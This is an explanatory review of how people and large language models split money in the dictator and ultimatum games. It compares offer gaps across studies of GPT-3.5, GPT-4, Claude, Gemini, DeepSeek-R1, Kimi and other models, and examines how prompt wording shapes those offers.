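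Together these results suggest that the gap partly reflects suppressed generosity in the dictator game. For example, a proposer's first impulse might be to give 35%. In the ultimatum game, she raises her offer to 40% to reduce the risk of refusal. In the dictator game, she stops to think, realizes that she faces no consequences, and gives only 15%. Her gap is 25 points, but fear of refusal added only five points to her ultimatum offer. Her dictator offer therefore understates how much generosity went into her ultimatum offer.

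A defender of the strategic account could reply that the missing correlation concerns two ultimatum games, so it bears only indirectly on the offer gap. The students also answered the question about refusals after the games and only for a 20% offer, while a proposer choosing between 40% and 50% cares about the chance that the responder will refuse those offers. The difference between two rough answers is also rougher than either answer alone, which tends to hide real correlations. Inaba and colleagues ask for caution because the students weren't paid for accurate guesses and everyone played the games in the same order.

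Other results from the same experiment support the strategic account. Students who expected more refusals offered more in the standard ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.38), but expected refusals were barely related to what they gave in the dictator game (0.12). If these expectations had only reflected general generosity, they should have gone with higher offers in both games. The evidence from the puzzles is also weaker than it first appears, because the correlation between test scores and the gap itself was only 0.18, at the edge of statistical significance. However, a comparison of high and low scorers across all three games did find a clear difference.

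Another, more basic reply is that if someone withholds money as soon as the other player can't retaliate, her fairness depended on the threat, whether she calculated her ultimatum offer or simply stopped being generous once it was safe. The gap correctly predicts how she treats people who can't refuse. On this view, Inaba and Yamagishi have shown how the threat works without showing that something else causes the gap. The reply is convincing if the gap measures how behaviour changes when the threat is removed, but not if it is supposed to divide one ultimatum offer into two motives.

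### Weakening the threat by degrees

The dictator game removes the threat of refusal. Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, weakened it gradually by having a refusal multiply both players' shares by a number called delta. At delta = 0, this is the standard ultimatum game. At delta = 0.9, a refusal costs each player only 10% of their share, and at delta = 1 it costs nothing, so the proposer is in effect a dictator. Selfish responders would accept any positive offer whenever delta is below 1, so standard game theory predicts that offers won't change as delta rises.

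Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives a different prediction. After a refusal, the proposer now gets delta × v(x) instead of 0, so she chooses x to maximise:

[p(x) + (1 − p(x)) × delta] × v(x)

For the three proposers in the worked example, with unchanged expectations, the best offers are:

| Proposer | delta = 0 | delta = 0.5 | delta = 0.75 | delta = 0.9 | delta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
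| b = 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| b = 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The selfish proposer (b = 0) and the one with some concern for fairness (b = 0.4) make identical offers at both ends of the scale, so the offer gap cannot distinguish them. Between those ends, a moderate threat is enough to keep the b = 0.4 proposer at 40%, while the selfish one stops trying to satisfy the responder much earlier as the threat weakens. The calculation assumes that minimum acceptable offers stay the same as delta changes. Suleiman found that both players' behaviour and beliefs changed systematically with delta, so real offers may not follow these figures.

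In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) report that proposers did offer less as delta rose. They wanted to know whether this was true of everyone, so before the bargaining they gave 183 students at Leiden University nine choices between ways of allocating points to themselves and a stranger. In one choice, the options were 500 points each, 560 for the student and 300 for the stranger, or 500 for the student and 100 for the stranger. Students who consistently preferred equal and jointly large outcomes were classed as "prosocial", and those who consistently maximised their own points or their lead over the stranger were classed as "proself". The students then divided 100 chips with delta at either 0 or 0.9.

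| Students | Offer at delta = 0 | Offer at delta = 0.9 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proself | 45.8% | 31.7% | 14.1 |
| Prosocial | 48.4% | 44.8% | 3.6 |

Proself and prosocial students made similar offers in the standard game. When refusal cost little, proself students offered much less, while the small drop among prosocial students was not statistically significant. This is good evidence for the idea behind the offer gap, because a separate measure of how people value others' payoffs predicted, at least at the group level, whose offers would fall when the threat of refusal weakened.

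An earlier experiment by van Dijk and colleagues produced the same pattern without changing the cost of refusal. Each chip was worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an even split of the chips only looked fair. Proself students offered 58 of the 100 chips when responders knew this and 43 when they didn't. Prosocial students offered 59 and 56. Responders could refuse in both versions, but those who didn't know what the chips were worth to the proposer were less likely to recognise an unfair offer.

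Van Dijk and colleagues also report that expected acceptance statistically explained the effect of delta on offers. This gives limited support to the strategic account, because they asked each student how likely the responder was to accept the offer the student had just made. Students who had offered little naturally expected less acceptance. Proself students at delta = 0.9 thought refusal more likely than proself students in the standard game did, but still offered less, apparently because they would lose little if the responder refused.

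### Does a powerless recipient attract more generosity?

If proposers responded only to the threat of rejection, they should offer least when that threat disappears. Handgraaf and others found otherwise in a modified ultimatum game (*Less power or powerless?*, 2008). Proposers offered less as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but offered more again when recipients had no power at all. The researchers attribute the increase to proposers seeing the situation differently, because a completely powerless recipient evoked feelings of social responsibility. People in the recipient's position didn't foresee this and preferred having a little power to having none.

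If the recipient's powerlessness itself prompts giving, the dictator offer partly reflects a sense of responsibility that was absent from the ultimatum game. The gap would then understate the effect of the threat of rejection, which is the opposite of the bias from suppressed generosity. It could even be negative, as it has been in a few experiments on people. Offers would also drop more when a full threat is replaced by a very weak one than when it is removed entirely, as in the dictator game.

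A more recent experiment found no such rebound. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 Finnish students into groups of one proposer and three responders for 20 rounds. The proposer divided 100 points and had to give each responder at least 10. Responders could then pay into a common pot to try to take away the proposer's share. Taking the share was easy, moderately hard, very hard or impossible, depending on the group. An equal division would have given the three responders 75 points in total.

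| Difficulty of refusal | Mean total offer to the three responders |
|---|---|
| Easy | 65.8% |
| Medium | 62.6% |
| Hard | 52.4% |
| Impossible | 51.2% |

The possibility of refusal affected offers immediately. In round two, before anyone knew that responders might be able to act, offers did not differ significantly between the groups. In round three, when players knew the rules but no proposer had yet lost points, proposers offered 67% in the easy version and 49% in the impossible version. Later refusals had no detectable effect on offers. Proposers were reacting to what responders could do, as the strategic account requires, and did not need to learn from punishment.

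The experiment does not directly test the result in *Less power or powerless?*, because responders kept their own shares after a refusal and lost whatever they had paid into the pot. The same people also met repeatedly, and sharing with three recipients may have weakened any feeling of responsibility towards one of them.

Afterwards, Gordon and Puurtinen asked the players how many points it would have been fair for the proposer to keep. Proposers said 30 on average in the easy version and 45 in the impossible version. The differences between versions narrowly missed statistical significance for proposers and responders together, and the proposers may have been justifying what they had already done. But if people's idea of a fair share shifts with the other side's power, the assumption that preferences stay the same when the threat disappears is wrong even for proposers who sincerely try to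 be fair.

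## What did the first studies that played both games with language models find?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both games and found that the size and direction of the gap differed between models. One version of GPT-3.5 recommended giving away far more when the other player couldn't refuse, the reverse of what people do. Another version offered more when the other player could refuse, as people do, and GPT-4 offered exactly half in both games. These models are now several generations old, and studies of their successors often include both games but seldom report both offers.

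### Advice from GPT-3.5

Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, for advice. Each prompt described one of the games from the point of view of a person who had 10 euros and wanted to know how much to send to the other player. The researchers asked for advice partly because people consult chatbots about such choices. They also doubted that a model could answer for itself, since its training data contain nothing about its own qualities.

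The researchers varied the temperature and the description of the person asking. Some prompts gave no personal details, and others gave one of three age groups and one of three genders. The researchers collected 1,000 replies for every combination, or about 30,000 per game. Most of the experiment's 599,244 valid replies came from other tasks, such as deciding whether a responder should accept a given offer.

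| Temperature | Dictator advice | Ultimatum advice | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 38.4% | −27.3 |
| 1.0 | 64.5% | 41.6% | −22.9 |
| 1.5 | 63.0% | 44.0% | −19.0 |
| All | 64.4% | 41.3% | −23.1 |

The advised ultimatum offer is close to the human average of about 40%, but the advised dictator offer is more than twice the human average of about 28%. The negative gap therefore comes almost entirely from the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer.

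As the temperature rises, both averages move towards 50% and the gap narrows. Extra randomness alone could cause this, because a model that picked any whole number from 0 to 10 with equal probability would average 5 euros in both games, and a higher temperature brings the replies somewhat closer to that. The gap at a temperature of 0.5 is therefore probably the best guide to the answers the model was most likely to give. Schmidt and colleagues had also planned to collect replies at a temperature of zero, but a coding mistake prevented it, and OpenAI had updated the model by the time they noticed.

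The reversal was similar for advisees of every gender and for those under 51. Advisees aged 51 to 70 received more extreme advice.

Inequity aversion can't explain why the model recommended giving more than half on average, because a player who follows the formula of Fehr and Schmidt (a different Schmidt) stops giving once the shares are equal.

Another task in the experiment supports this. The person asking had to accept a fixed division of the 10 euros or reject it and leave both players with nothing. The model almost never recommended rejecting a division that gave that person 1 euro and the other player 9, but it recommended rejection in more than 35% of replies when the person asking would get all 10 euros. Its advice showed much more aversion to being ahead than to being behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

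### Did the model understand refusal?

Schmidt and colleagues also gave the model comprehension questions, like those experimenters use to check whether human players understand the rules. It answered the questions about the dictator game correctly in all ten attempts. For the ultimatum game, they asked how much money person A ends up with if A proposes to send 2 euros and person B rejects. The correct answer is 0, but the model consistently answered 10.

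It did no better when the prompt described the responder's position. When asked what B has after accepting 2 euros, it answered 7 euros eight times and 2 euros only twice. When asked what B has after rejecting the offer, it was wrong every time.

The error about person A removes the threat of rejection, because a proposer who kept all 10 euros after a refusal would have no selfish reason to raise her offer. The researchers comment that 10 euros would have been the right answer in a dictator game, and suggest that the model may not fully distinguish the two games. But a dictator who sends 2 euros keeps 8, so 10 would be wrong there too. The model may have been describing a more familiar situation, in which someone turns down a gift and the giver still has all 10 euros. Chan and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they turned the game into everyday stories.

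This misunderstanding could explain the absence of a positive gap, but not a gap of −23 points. A generous adviser who believed refusals were harmless would have no reason to recommend different amounts in the two games. Something in the ultimatum prompt lowered the recommended offer by more than 2 euros, although fear of refusal should have raised it.

Schmidt and colleagues offer several explanations. People may praise altruism in writing more than they practise it, so a model that learns from their writing would give generous advice. OpenAI's training on human feedback may also have made the model more prosocial. The researchers acknowledge that neither idea explains why the ultimatum advice was so ordinary. They suggest that the ultimatum game may match the training data more closely or contain clearer fairness cues. They also suggest that the model may treat the dictator game as an occasion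 for kindness and the ultimatum game as a competition, though their experiment could not measure this.

Simple recall of published results is an unlikely explanation. It would account for the ultimatum advice, but a model that also repeated the published dictator offers would show the same gap between the two games as humans do.

The contrast between kindness and competition fits the two averages better, and a further result gives it a little support. In some dictator prompts, the recipient had earlier given the person asking a gift of between 1 and 10 euros. The recommended amount rose by about 45 cents for each euro of the gift, as one would expect if the advice was to return favours. Yet in the researchers' statistical model, the recommended amount was about 1.30 euros lower after a gift of 1 euro than after no gift. Perhaps any earlier transfer makes the question one about repaying a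 gift, just as the rule about refusal may have made it one about bargaining.

The model almost never advised responders to refuse at a temperature of 0.5, and even at 1.5 such advice seldom exceeded 10% of replies. If responders followed this advice, a proposer could safely offer 1 euro. The model's advice to responders therefore doesn't explain the 41% offer it recommended to proposers in the ultimatum game, though an adviser could think responders should accept low offers and still expect them to refuse.

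### ChatGPT against a large pool of people

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, asked models what they would do themselves. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 (which they call ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4) each play every role in six games 30 times, in separate sessions. The models received the same instructions as human players on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. The human data for the games came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, in more than 50 countries.

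ChatGPT-4 gave away half in the dictator game and offered half in the ultimatum game in every session, so its offer gap was zero. ChatGPT-3's answers varied, but it typically offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Both models were more generous on average than the human players in both games. Both always gave something as dictators, while many people gave nothing.

To compare models with people, the researchers drew one answer at random from the model and one from the human data, and checked which was more common among people. They repeated the draw 10,000 times for each role. A model passes this version of the Turing test if its answer is the more common one at least as often as the human answer is.

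In the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4's even split was more typical than the human answer in 66% of draws (a win) and equally typical in the other 34% (a tie). In the dictator game, it won 46% of draws and lost 34%. ChatGPT-3 won 35% of its ultimatum draws and lost 46%, and it won 14% of its dictator draws and lost 75%.

ChatGPT-3 had a gap in the human direction and ChatGPT-4 had none, but the test results don't reflect this because the test treats each game separately. Half is a common human answer in both games, so a player who always chooses it looks typical in each. The test does not measure whether the same player would have given both answers, so passing it is not evidence that a player responds to the threat of rejection as humans do.

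Mei and colleagues interpret ChatGPT-4's equal splits as a consistent priority on fairness. They also estimated what goals would best explain the models' choices across all the games. Write w for the weight a player puts on her own payoff. Their simpler formula values an outcome at:

w × own payoff + (1 − w) × other player's payoff

The best-fitting weight was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. In the dictator game, however, this formula can't explain an even split, as the researchers point out. The two payoffs always add up to the same total, so a player with w = 0.5 would be equally happy with any division. Their second formula replaces each payoff with its square root and squares the result, which makes balanced outcomes more attractive:

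(w × √own payoff + (1 − w) × √other player's payoff)²

The best dictator offer is then (1 − w)² / (w² + (1 − w)²). A player with w = 0.5 gives half, and one with w = 0.6 gives 31%. A modest difference in weights is enough to separate ChatGPT-4's dictator offer from one close to the human average.

For the ultimatum game alone, the best-fitting weight in the simpler formula was 1, which means pure selfishness. ChatGPT-4 earned more than the human players in that game and less in every other game. Offering half pays reasonably well when many responders reject smaller offers, so a careful selfish player might also do it. The evidence that ChatGPT-4 puts weight on the other player's payoff therefore has to come from its dictator offer, where generosity brings no return.

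As a responder, ChatGPT-4 most often set its minimum acceptable offer at $1, with a second cluster of answers at $50. Without changing the game, the researchers also told it to act as someone in a particular occupation. It usually accepted $1 as a mathematician and usually demanded $50 as a legislator.

ChatGPT-3 also gave significantly more as a dictator when the researchers asked it to explain its decision or told it that a game host was watching. Either change would narrow the gap between its ultimatum and dictator offers unless its ultimatum offers rose as much. It tended to make higher ultimatum offers after playing the responder, so its gap partly depends on which roles it has already played. ChatGPT-4's ultimatum offer stayed the same after it played the responder.

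Researchers can check whether asking for reasons changes the results by running each game with and without that request. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, with one version of its prompts asking only for the answer and another asking for step-by-step reasoning and then the answer.

The two studies reached opposite results for models that are both called GPT-3.5. However, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo are different models, and one was advising a person about 10 euros while the other was deciding for itself. Either difference could matter. Araujo and Uhlig's experiment suggests the second could, because it showed a large shift between playing and advising.

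### Later models

Xie et al. (2024) had five chatbots play the dictator and ultimatum games, among others: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Across the games as a whole, the chatbots behaved differently from one another, so other developers' models may not split money evenly as GPT-4 did.

Zhang and colleagues examined the internal activity of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see whether similar processes drive its choices in both games. They compared its activity under a prompt that called it generous and one that called it selfish, and identified features that differed consistently. They then removed both labels and added the difference directly to the model's activity, a technique known as steering. Steering towards generosity moved dictator offers towards half, and steering towards selfishness moved them towards zero.

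The adjustment came entirely from the dictator game, but it shifted ultimatum offers in the same directions. It had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just raising or lowering every number the model produced. Generosity in the two games therefore seems to depend on some of the same internal processes in this model, which roughly fits the assumption behind the subtraction that preferences are the same in both games. The result doesn't show whether the model also considers that the other player could refuse its offer.

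Steering moved the model's own offers and the smallest offer it would accept as a responder in the same direction. A player who became kinder would offer more but should also accept less. Offering more while demanding more suggests a stronger tendency towards equal shares, which could come from inequity aversion or an equal-split rule.

### The 2026 comparison of 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison across developers. It covers 25 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 38 games, including the ultimatum and dictator games.

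Affonso reports that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game and that OpenAI's newest models offered less, but gives no figure for the OpenAI models. The paper reports no dictator offers for any model, so readers can't calculate the gap from it, but they could from the underlying data, which are public.

Such gaps would not be directly comparable with those from single-round games. Most of the 38 games ran for ten rounds against the same player, who could see all earlier rounds, and the ultimatum and dictator games are not among the listed exceptions. In a repeated ultimatum game, refusing an early offer can bring better ones later, so the threat of rejection is stronger than in a single round. The nine most advanced models also played each game only once against each opponent, and those opponents were simple programs following fixed rules.

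Another part of the study gives more direct evidence of what recent models do when the other player can no longer retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, each player chooses whether to cooperate. Everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player gains by not cooperating. If the players know they will play ten rounds, they can punish bad behaviour in a later round unless it happens in the last one.

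| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost stopped cooperating in round 10, when nobody could punish them anymore. Both had usually cooperated at the start, so a test of only the early rounds would have shown little difference between them and Claude Opus 4.6. The drop from round 9 to round 10 is similar to the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers because it compares behaviour with and without the threat of retaliation, though it doesn't involve offers of money.

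Claude Opus 4.6 shows no drop. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but also allows that such models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. An offer gap of zero is ambiguous in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the other player's behaviour, cooperating 93% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the other player had not. If it is insensitive to threats, that insensitivity is limited to what the other player could do next.

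GPT-5 Nano's drop was small for a different reason. It hardly cooperated in any round, so its cooperation had little room to fall, much like the offers of a proposer who gives almost nothing in both games.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 apply to their successors. Among OpenAI's small models, average cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. These cooperation rates don't show whether offers in the two bargaining games have shifted as much.

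### The offers side by side

Published figures for both games are scarce. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) gathers fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games and notes that their abstracts rarely give the size of the difference. The survey relies heavily on those abstracts, so the full papers may report more figures.

Teo also proposes that models reproduce the textbook solutions of famous games because those solutions appear in their training data. The offers in the table below don't fit this proposal, since the textbook solution is to give little or nothing and all of these models offered well above that. The proposal fits the responder results better, since ChatGPT-4's most common minimum acceptable offer was $1, the textbook answer.

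| Study | Player | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oosterbeek and colleagues minus Engel | People | 28.3% | 40.4% | 12.1 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), as adviser | 64.4% | 41.3% | −23.1 |
| Mei and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Above the average of the human players | Above its own dictator offer | Positive |
| Mei and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
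| Affonso | Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | 40–50% | – |

Of these models, only GPT-4 in the study by Mei and colleagues clearly splits the money equally in both games. Text-davinci-003 does not, even though one of its two average offers is above half and the other is below. Anthropic's newer models may do so, but a careful selfish proposer would also offer about half in the ultimatum game, and the paper does not report the dictator offers that would settle the question.

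## What did the ten-model comparison of 2026 find?

Of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as humans do. The other five offered more in the dictator game, sometimes by a wide margin. The researchers conclude that this second group failed to tell the games apart. That conclusion is open to doubt because the prompts included advice to offer as little as possible, with a longer argument for doing so in the ultimatum game.

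### The experiment

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, had villagers in India play the ultimatum game for four sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues gave language models the same instructions with small additions, wrote a matching version for the dictator game, and added a fifth sum of 200,000 rupees.

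Some of the villagers had earned money in an earlier task, 493 rupees on average, while others had earned nothing. Each prompt therefore sets the model's prior wealth at either 493 rupees or zero. The prompt opens with the request "Respond to the following prompt as if you are human" and ends with an instruction to answer with only a number.

The researchers tested 20 conditions, combining two games, two levels of wealth and five sums. They ran each condition 150 times on every model at its default temperature, for up to 3,000 replies per model. They discarded replies that strayed too far from the requested format. This mainly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 19% of its ultimatum replies and 16% of its dictator replies.

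Two of the model names are uncertain. The paper's text refers to Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, but the identifiers in its appendix belong to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The summary table also has a reversed heading, so "yes" appears to mark the models that offered more in the dictator game when it actually marks those that offered more in the ultimatum game.

### The gap for each model

Polachek and colleagues publish mean offers for each sum but no overall gap. The averages and gaps below were calculated for this report from those means, with all five sums weighted equally. Model names follow the paper's text.

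| Model | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Offer gap (points) | Lowest and highest gap at a single sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3% | 18.8% | +15.5 | +6.4 to +26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.4% | +15.0 | +10.4 to +23.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 45.3% | +11.2 | +1.4 to +29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 | −5.9 to +19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 | +2.2 to +6.2 |
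| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 36.7% | −4.3 | −15.0 to +20.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8% | 1.5% | −5.3 | −13.1 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 34.7% | −11.5 | −18.7 to −5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 22.5% | −26.3 | −32.3 to −17.6 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6% | 5.1% | −29.5 | −46.5 to −11.9 |

Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had average gaps within the human range of 12 to 16 points, but Opus 4.1 offered much less in both games. Gemini 2.5 Pro's offers were a little below the human averages of about 40% in the ultimatum game and 28% in the dictator game, while Opus 4.1 offered 19% and 3%. Opus 4.1's strategic share was 0.82, compared with 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

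GPT-5.1's gap between ultimatum and dictator offers varied widely around its average. With 2,000 rupees to divide, it offered 43% in the ultimatum game and 13% in the dictator game, a gap of 30 points. With 200,000 rupees, it offered 48% and 47%. Its ultimatum offers stayed between 42% and 50% throughout, so most of the variation in the gap came from its dictator offers. Anyone who tested it only at the largest sum would probably have concluded that it splits money almost evenly whatever the rules.

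### Small gaps in DeepSeek-R1 and Sonnet 4.5

DeepSeek-R1 and Sonnet 4.5 have average gaps of about four points, in opposite directions, but neither plays like a participant who gives half in both games.

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, gave away almost nothing as a dictator, whatever the sum. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, but it sometimes offered much more, which raised the average to 3.7%. The gap between its ultimatum and dictator offers was the smallest of the ten models, yet its strategic share was almost exactly 1, as it was for the selfish proposer who expects the responder to accept $1. The gap was small because the model offered little in both games, so it isn't a sign of intrinsic fairness.

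Sonnet 4.5 made substantial offers in both games, and its gap changed sign with the sum.

| Sum (rupees) | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.0% | 38.5% | −11.5 |
| 200 | 50.0% | 40.0% | −10.0 |
| 2,000 | 20.0% | 40.0% | +20.0 |
| 20,000 | 35.0% | 30.0% | −5.0 |
| 200,000 | 50.0% | 35.0% | −15.0 |

At 200 rupees, all 300 dictator replies were identical, and so were all 300 ultimatum replies. This was also true at 2,000 rupees, so the reversal between those sums isn't an accident of sampling. The model seems to switch between a few round fractions. At 20,000 rupees, for example, the dictator mean and its standard error match those of an even mixture of 20% and 50% answers.

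The rules are the same at every sum, so it is hard to see why Sonnet 4.5 should take the threat of refusal into account at 2,000 rupees but not at 200. If Polachek and colleagues had used only the 2,000-rupee game, they would have classed the model as strategic, with a wider gap than any model's average in the table above. Its overall gap of −4.3 points depends heavily on which sums they chose.

### What DeepSeek-R1 wrote about refusal

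Polachek and colleagues print two examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In both, the model is an ultimatum proposer with 20 rupees to divide and 493 rupees of prior wealth.

The reasoning in the first example starts with the textbook argument that a rational responder should accept any positive amount. It then adds that real people often refuse low offers because they find them unfair, so an offer of 1 or 2 rupees might insult the responder and cost the proposer the other 18 or 19. It also includes the claims that proposers commonly offer 30% to 40% and that people often refuse less than 20%, which here means less than 4 rupees. After comparing offers between 3 and 6 rupees, the model chooses 5 as "a safer bet".

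In the second example, the model's reasoning includes the same knowledge but doesn't settle what the question requires. It treats the instructions as steering the answer towards 1 rupee, and the request to respond as a human as pointing to something like 5, 8 or 10. It considers whether the person asking wants a realistic human answer or a demonstration of game theory, reverses itself many times, and ends with "Maybe 5".

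Both examples lead to an offer of 25%, about four times the model's average for that sum. If every reply had offered either 1 or 5 rupees, only about one in 15 would have offered 5, so the examples illustrate the model's less common, more generous answers. The researchers print no reasoning behind a one-rupee offer, but they report that the model's reasoning explicitly covers how little it can offer without risking refusal.

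This makes threat insensitivity, in the sense of overlooking the threat, an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek-R1's small gap. The model had the information that a refusal would leave both players with nothing, and a rough estimate of which offers people refuse. It may usually have relied on the argument in its instructions that a responder who wants money will accept any offer.

Araujo and Uhlig also found that some models offered the other player shares so high that they looked altruistic, but the models' stated reason was the risk of refusal. The same concern can therefore accompany an offer of 25% or of almost everything.

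### The advice in the prompts

Andersen's team wanted to know whether responders would still refuse an unfair share when a great deal of money was at stake. To test this, they needed low offers, which proposers in ordinary ultimatum games rarely make. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, suggest that this is why the instructions explained to proposers the reasoning behind an offer of almost zero.

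The explanation seems to have worked. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 88% of the villagers' offers were below 30% of the sum. The average was 19%, less than half the usual figure. Novakova and Flegr also suspect that the framing contributed to the low offers.

Karagözoğlu and Urhan consider the advice harmless in the original experiment, because Andersen's team was studying responders. But Polachek and colleagues study proposers, the players the advice was meant to influence. They acknowledge this purpose in a footnote, and keep the advice so they can compare the models with the villagers.

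Their two prompts contain different amounts of advice:

- In the dictator prompt, two sentences explain that a proposer should give the minimum possible amount in order to leave with as much money as possible.
- In the ultimatum prompt, five sentences make the same recommendation and support it with the backward-induction argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, "no matter how low".

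The argument is valid for a responder who cares only about money, but many of the villagers evidently cared about something else. Among players without prior earnings, the refusal rate was 46% at 20 rupees, 36% at 200 and 20% at 2,000. Nobody refused at 20,000. At the smaller sums, a proposer who followed the advice would have run a serious risk of getting nothing.

The two games therefore differ in more than the rejection threat. The instructions discourage generosity more strongly in the ultimatum game, which would lower U and so narrow or reverse the gap. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' prompts for the two games contain no advice about how much to offer.

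### Could the advice produce a negative gap?

A model that couldn't tell the games apart should offer about the same amount in both. Kimi K1.5 gave away 35% as a dictator but offered 5% as an ultimatum proposer, so it was responding strongly to some difference between the prompts. GPT-3.5's advice to human players had a similarly puzzling negative gap, with lower offers in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

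The rejection threat alone can't explain such a drop. Suppose a proposer's favourite division gives the other player 40%. If she offered 20% in the ultimatum game, she would be proposing a division that she likes less and that the responder is more likely to refuse. Even if the instructions persuade her that the responder will accept anything, she still offers 40%, so her gap is zero. It can be negative only if the ultimatum prompt changes which division she prefers, or if she stops acting on her preference.

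Obedience would have that effect, because a model might treat the five sentences as an instruction to offer the minimum, whatever it would otherwise have chosen. Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers fit this account well. At stakes of 20 and 200 rupees, it offered one rupee, the smallest positive whole-rupee offer, in all 600 replies.

GPT-4 provides a looser comparison. When Mei and colleagues tested it, it always offered half in both games. With the prompts adapted from Andersen's team, it still gave 49% as a dictator, but its ultimatum offer fell to 22%. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4, and their prompts differed in many ways, but almost all of the change was in the ultimatum game, which had the longer argument for a low offer.

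The dictator prompt also recommends the minimum, but GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 mostly ignored that recommendation. Obedience can therefore explain their gaps only if the ultimatum prompt's longer argument was much more persuasive. It may have been, since it presents a tiny offer as one that a sensible responder would accept, while the dictator prompt appeals only to the proposer's own earnings.

The prompts differ in other ways that might matter. The dictator prompt contains a statement that the receiver's earnings depend on the model's decision, which could evoke the sense of responsibility that some researchers have found in people who face a powerless recipient. The ultimatum prompt makes the proposer's earnings depend on the responder. This could make the game look like a contest, where low offers are normal.

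The advice didn't affect every model in the same way. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also received the longer argument and still offered more in the ultimatum game. Opus 4.1 followed the dictator advice almost completely but departed from the ultimatum advice by offering 19%. Its ultimatum offer might have been higher without the argument, in which case the published figures understate its gap. Polachek and colleagues didn't test the models without the advice, so it is unknown how much the advice contributed to any of the ten gaps.

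### The effect of one repeated sentence

The researchers also tested a second ultimatum prompt with different wording, adding "Respond as if you are human" just before the final request for a number. The prompt already opened with nearly the same instruction, so the new sentence added emphasis but no information. The researchers expected it to raise offers and collected another 150 replies per condition to test this.

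In the table below, the offer with the repeated sentence is each model's original average plus the effect that Polachek and colleagues estimate for that model. The exception is Sonnet 4.5, which always offered 30%, so the table uses the published figure. The researchers did not repeat the sentence in the dictator game, so both gaps use the same dictator offer.

| Model | Ultimatum offer, original prompt | Ultimatum offer, sentence repeated | Original gap (points) | Gap with sentence repeated (points) |
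|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 19% | 39% | +15 | +36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 38% | +15 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 45% | +11 | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 22% | +10 | +7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 11% | +4 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 30% | −4 | −11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | −5 | −2 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −11 | −6 |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 37% | −26 | −11 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 35% | −30 | +1 |

The repeated sentence moved ultimatum offers up or down by about nine points on average, while the original gaps between ultimatum and dictator offers averaged about 13 points in size. Repeating a request that the models had already received therefore had about two-thirds as large an effect as changing the game.

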